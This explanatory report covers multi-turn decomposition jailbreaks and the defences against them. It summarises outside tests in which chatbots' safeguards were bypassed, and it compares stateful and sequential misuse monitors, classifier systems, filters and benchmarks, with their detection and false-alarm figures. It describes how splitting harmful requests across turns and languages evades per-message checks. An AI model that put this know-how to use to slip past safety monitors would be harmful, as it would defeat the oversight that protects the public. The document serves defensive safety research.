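Two outside tests in 2026 examined publicly available chatbots. In one, in July, researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports success rates as high as 88%, citing the Wall Street Journal.

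The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. It made the results public in November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first. But each then produced an attack plan in under 12 hours, and GAO described the plans as "verified, feasible", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

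GAO's assessment of feasibility is useful because neither HarmScore nor the GPT-4o judge measures whether an answer would work. But GAO tested each chatbot on only one scenario, too few to estimate a success rate. Professional investigators and security researchers may also be more persistent and better informed than the average person. The two tests are some evidence that the findings of *Speak Easy* apply beyond obsolete models, though neither isolated the effect of splitting a request or changing language.

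## What the findings imply for defences

Chan and colleagues did not test any defence against Speak Easy. They hoped that exposing the weakness would encourage protective measures before people exploited it at scale, and they asked that safety work focus more on "realistic user settings". Any more specific implications for defences are inferences from their results.

The findings most strongly suggest that a safeguard that checks each message separately will miss harm that appears only in the whole conversation. GPT-4o refused most harmful requests sent whole but almost none of those split across several messages, and a stricter filter of the same kind would probably not help much. A question about what a lemonade stand costs to run doesn't show whether the person wants a full tutorial. A developer who blocked such questions would also block everyone who asks them for ordinary reasons.

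The findings also seem to imply that safety training should carry over between languages, but the study supports this less strongly. Translation alone did not make attacks on GPT-4o more successful, and when requests were also split into steps, the gain from translation may have come from the extra attempts. Stronger evidence comes from the other studies, which found that some models were less safe in languages with little training text. Filters added around a model can have the same weakness, since they have to understand those languages too.

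Finally, developers should test models in ordinary conversations, because a benchmark that sends each request whole would not reveal how they handle split ones.

### Judging messages together

A stateful defence evaluates a series of messages together instead of each message alone. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for such defences and a simple defence of their own. A small model scores each message for how harmful it looks, and the system keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring messages from each account's history. When a new message arrives, a model checks the saved messages together for signs of misuse. If it finds them, the system refuses that user's later requests but still serves other users.

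To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues needed harmful and harmless messages on similar subjects. They had GPT-4.1 turn questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge into more dangerous ones. They kept only those that Claude models refused, weak models got wrong, and several less restricted strong models answered identically. About 1% of the candidates met all three conditions. The monitor had to tell sub-questions derived from these dangerous questions apart from sub-questions derived from the original test, which leading models answer freely.

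The results are given as AUC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

| Model used as the monitor | One message at a time | Saved messages together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), as released | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on examples of split requests | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

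Message history helped the larger model far more than the small one, perhaps because it takes some reasoning to work out what a set of harmless-looking questions adds up to. Brown and colleagues still conclude that split requests can often escape detection. Even the harmless messages in their test concerned risky subjects, which few messages in normal traffic do, and this made detection harder. But the trained monitor had learned from the same kind of split requests it was tested on, which made detection easier.

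### Stopping a conversation at the right time

A sequential monitor follows a single conversation as it unfolds. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed one in 2025 to detect harmful requests that have been split into smaller tasks. Each time a message arrives, a language model reads the conversation so far and rates whether the tasks in it together serve a harmful goal.

In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested a monitor of this design as one of 17 set-ups in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. To test decomposition, they used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from Chen and Joshi's team. Each harmful task was split into three to thirteen requests.

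The benchmark measures whether a monitor raises a flag and when it first does so. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the goal. A later flag can be useless, for example if the agent has already sent stolen data to someone. An earlier flag may interrupt a user who has done nothing wrong.

These are the results for four monitors on split requests, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations:

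| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, rating the tasks together (sequential monitor) | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, rating the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

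(The last two columns show each monitor's best result within the limit, so they may come from different sensitivity settings.)

The sequential monitor caught more harmful conversations than the other monitors but had the worst timing, almost always because it flagged too early. This was partly due to the scoring, since it often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful act. After an adjustment for this, it did about as well as the version that rates actions. Other early flags are harder to defend. Pramod and colleagues inspected a sample of 21 and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened.

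In the first row of the table, a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message did far better than the 0.60 that Brown and colleagues found for a filter on users' messages, which complicates the case against reading one message at a time. The tests differ in other ways, but a likely reason is that an agent must do the harmful thing, such as send a fraudulent email, and one message is enough to show it. A chatbot that only answers questions may never write anything that looks harmful by itself. Remembering the conversation therefore probably matters more for chatbots, which *Speak Easy* studied, than for agents.

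Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful. In most cases, monitors that rate actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations, although no harm followed. They warn against treating their high AUC figures as evidence that the monitors are ready to screen real traffic. A single model wrote all the agents' messages, and the transcripts were fixed, so the tests don't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them.

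### What companies use now

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system judged the user's message and Claude's answer separately. The new one uses an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message first and then reads the answer in the context of the conversation as Claude writes it. Anthropic can therefore block a request before Claude replies or stop a reply partway through.

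Anthropic had people search for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight test questions. They found 13 against the old system, or 0.019 per thousand attempts, and 2 against the exchange classifier, or 0.009 per thousand. The lower rate is encouraging, although it is based on only two jailbreaks.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheaper classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which received about 10% of traffic in one version. Many mistakes are acceptable at the first stage because it never refuses anything itself.

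In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version adds about 1% to the computing required and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. These results cover all kinds of jailbreaks but only a narrow set of weapons topics, so they don't show how well the system handles split requests specifically, or the more everyday harms in the benchmarks that Chan and colleagues used.

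OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, places classifiers around them, and searches for abuse afterwards. It reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for its Astra model have become better at handling "cross conversation context", which suggests that at least one large developer already looks for patterns beyond a single chat.

### Cheaper measures

Smaller developers may not be able to build systems like these. Talokar and colleagues used STING, their simulated user, to compare three simpler defences on Qwen3-Next.

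Llama Prompt Guard 2, a Meta filter that checks each user message for jailbreak attempts, reduced harmful task completion by only 3.8% in English and by 0.7% on average in six other languages. This fits the first inference from *Speak Easy*, since STING's messages resemble ordinary requests. OpenAI's moderation service, which also checked the agent's replies, reduced completion by about 10% on average. Its effect ranged from 17.2% in French to 2.4% in Telugu, which supports the point that filters also need to work across languages.

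Adding a safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's standing instructions worked much better. It reduced harmful task completion by 37.3% on average, with similar results in all seven languages, but also reduced performance on harmless tasks by 5.8%. The instruction gave the model no new information about the user, so the model must already have been able to recognise some of the harm it was helping with.

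All these reductions are relative. In English, the instruction would lower Qwen3-Next's score on harmful tasks from 67.8 out of 100 to about 41, still higher than the 35.1 it got from a single prompt with no defence. Talokar and colleagues used only single prompts to measure the side effects on harmless tasks, so the side effects in long, harmless conversations could be different.

### The cost of false alarms

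Malicious conversations are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million conversations are malicious. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching every malicious conversation would add only five true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the share of harmless queries that Anthropic's system refused, would reduce the false alarms to about 500. A rate of 10%, the limit in Pramod and colleagues' tests, would produce 99,990 false alarms.

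The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. The defence that Brown and colleagues built would lock out an innocent user. With Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks some high-risk requests and passes others to a less capable model. It is starting to consider how trustworthy an account seems, so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests. A second check, such as the stronger classifier in Anthropic's two-stage system, also reduces the harm from the first check's mistakes.

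Companies sometimes accept the false alarms. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That may be reasonable for one dangerous field, but a company could hardly block nearly every query on all the subjects in the *Speak Easy* benchmarks, which include legal and medical advice.

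Better monitors may not always remove this trade-off. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when harmless users ask for the same pieces as attackers, and the service can see nothing that distinguishes the two groups, stricter blocking also blocks more harmless requests.

### Tests still use single prompts

Standard tests have been slow to include conversations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) presents a new test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks. The test puts 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so a stateful defence would have no history to use, and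 a developer who added one could not expect a better grade.

The benchmark leaves out attacks that take several turns, use images or need privileged access to a system. Maple and colleagues explain that these "require different access assumptions, modalities, and evaluation protocols". Only the last reason seems to apply to an ordinary text conversation, because the user needs no special access and types only text. A conversation does need a different protocol, because the benchmark compares two replies to the same request, while testing a conversation requires someone to decide what the user says next, when to stop and which replies to judge.

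Maple and colleagues describe these limits as specific to the current release. For version 1.1, they plan more human-checked answers, a better automatic judge and a wider range of jailbreaks, but they don't mention tests over several turns.
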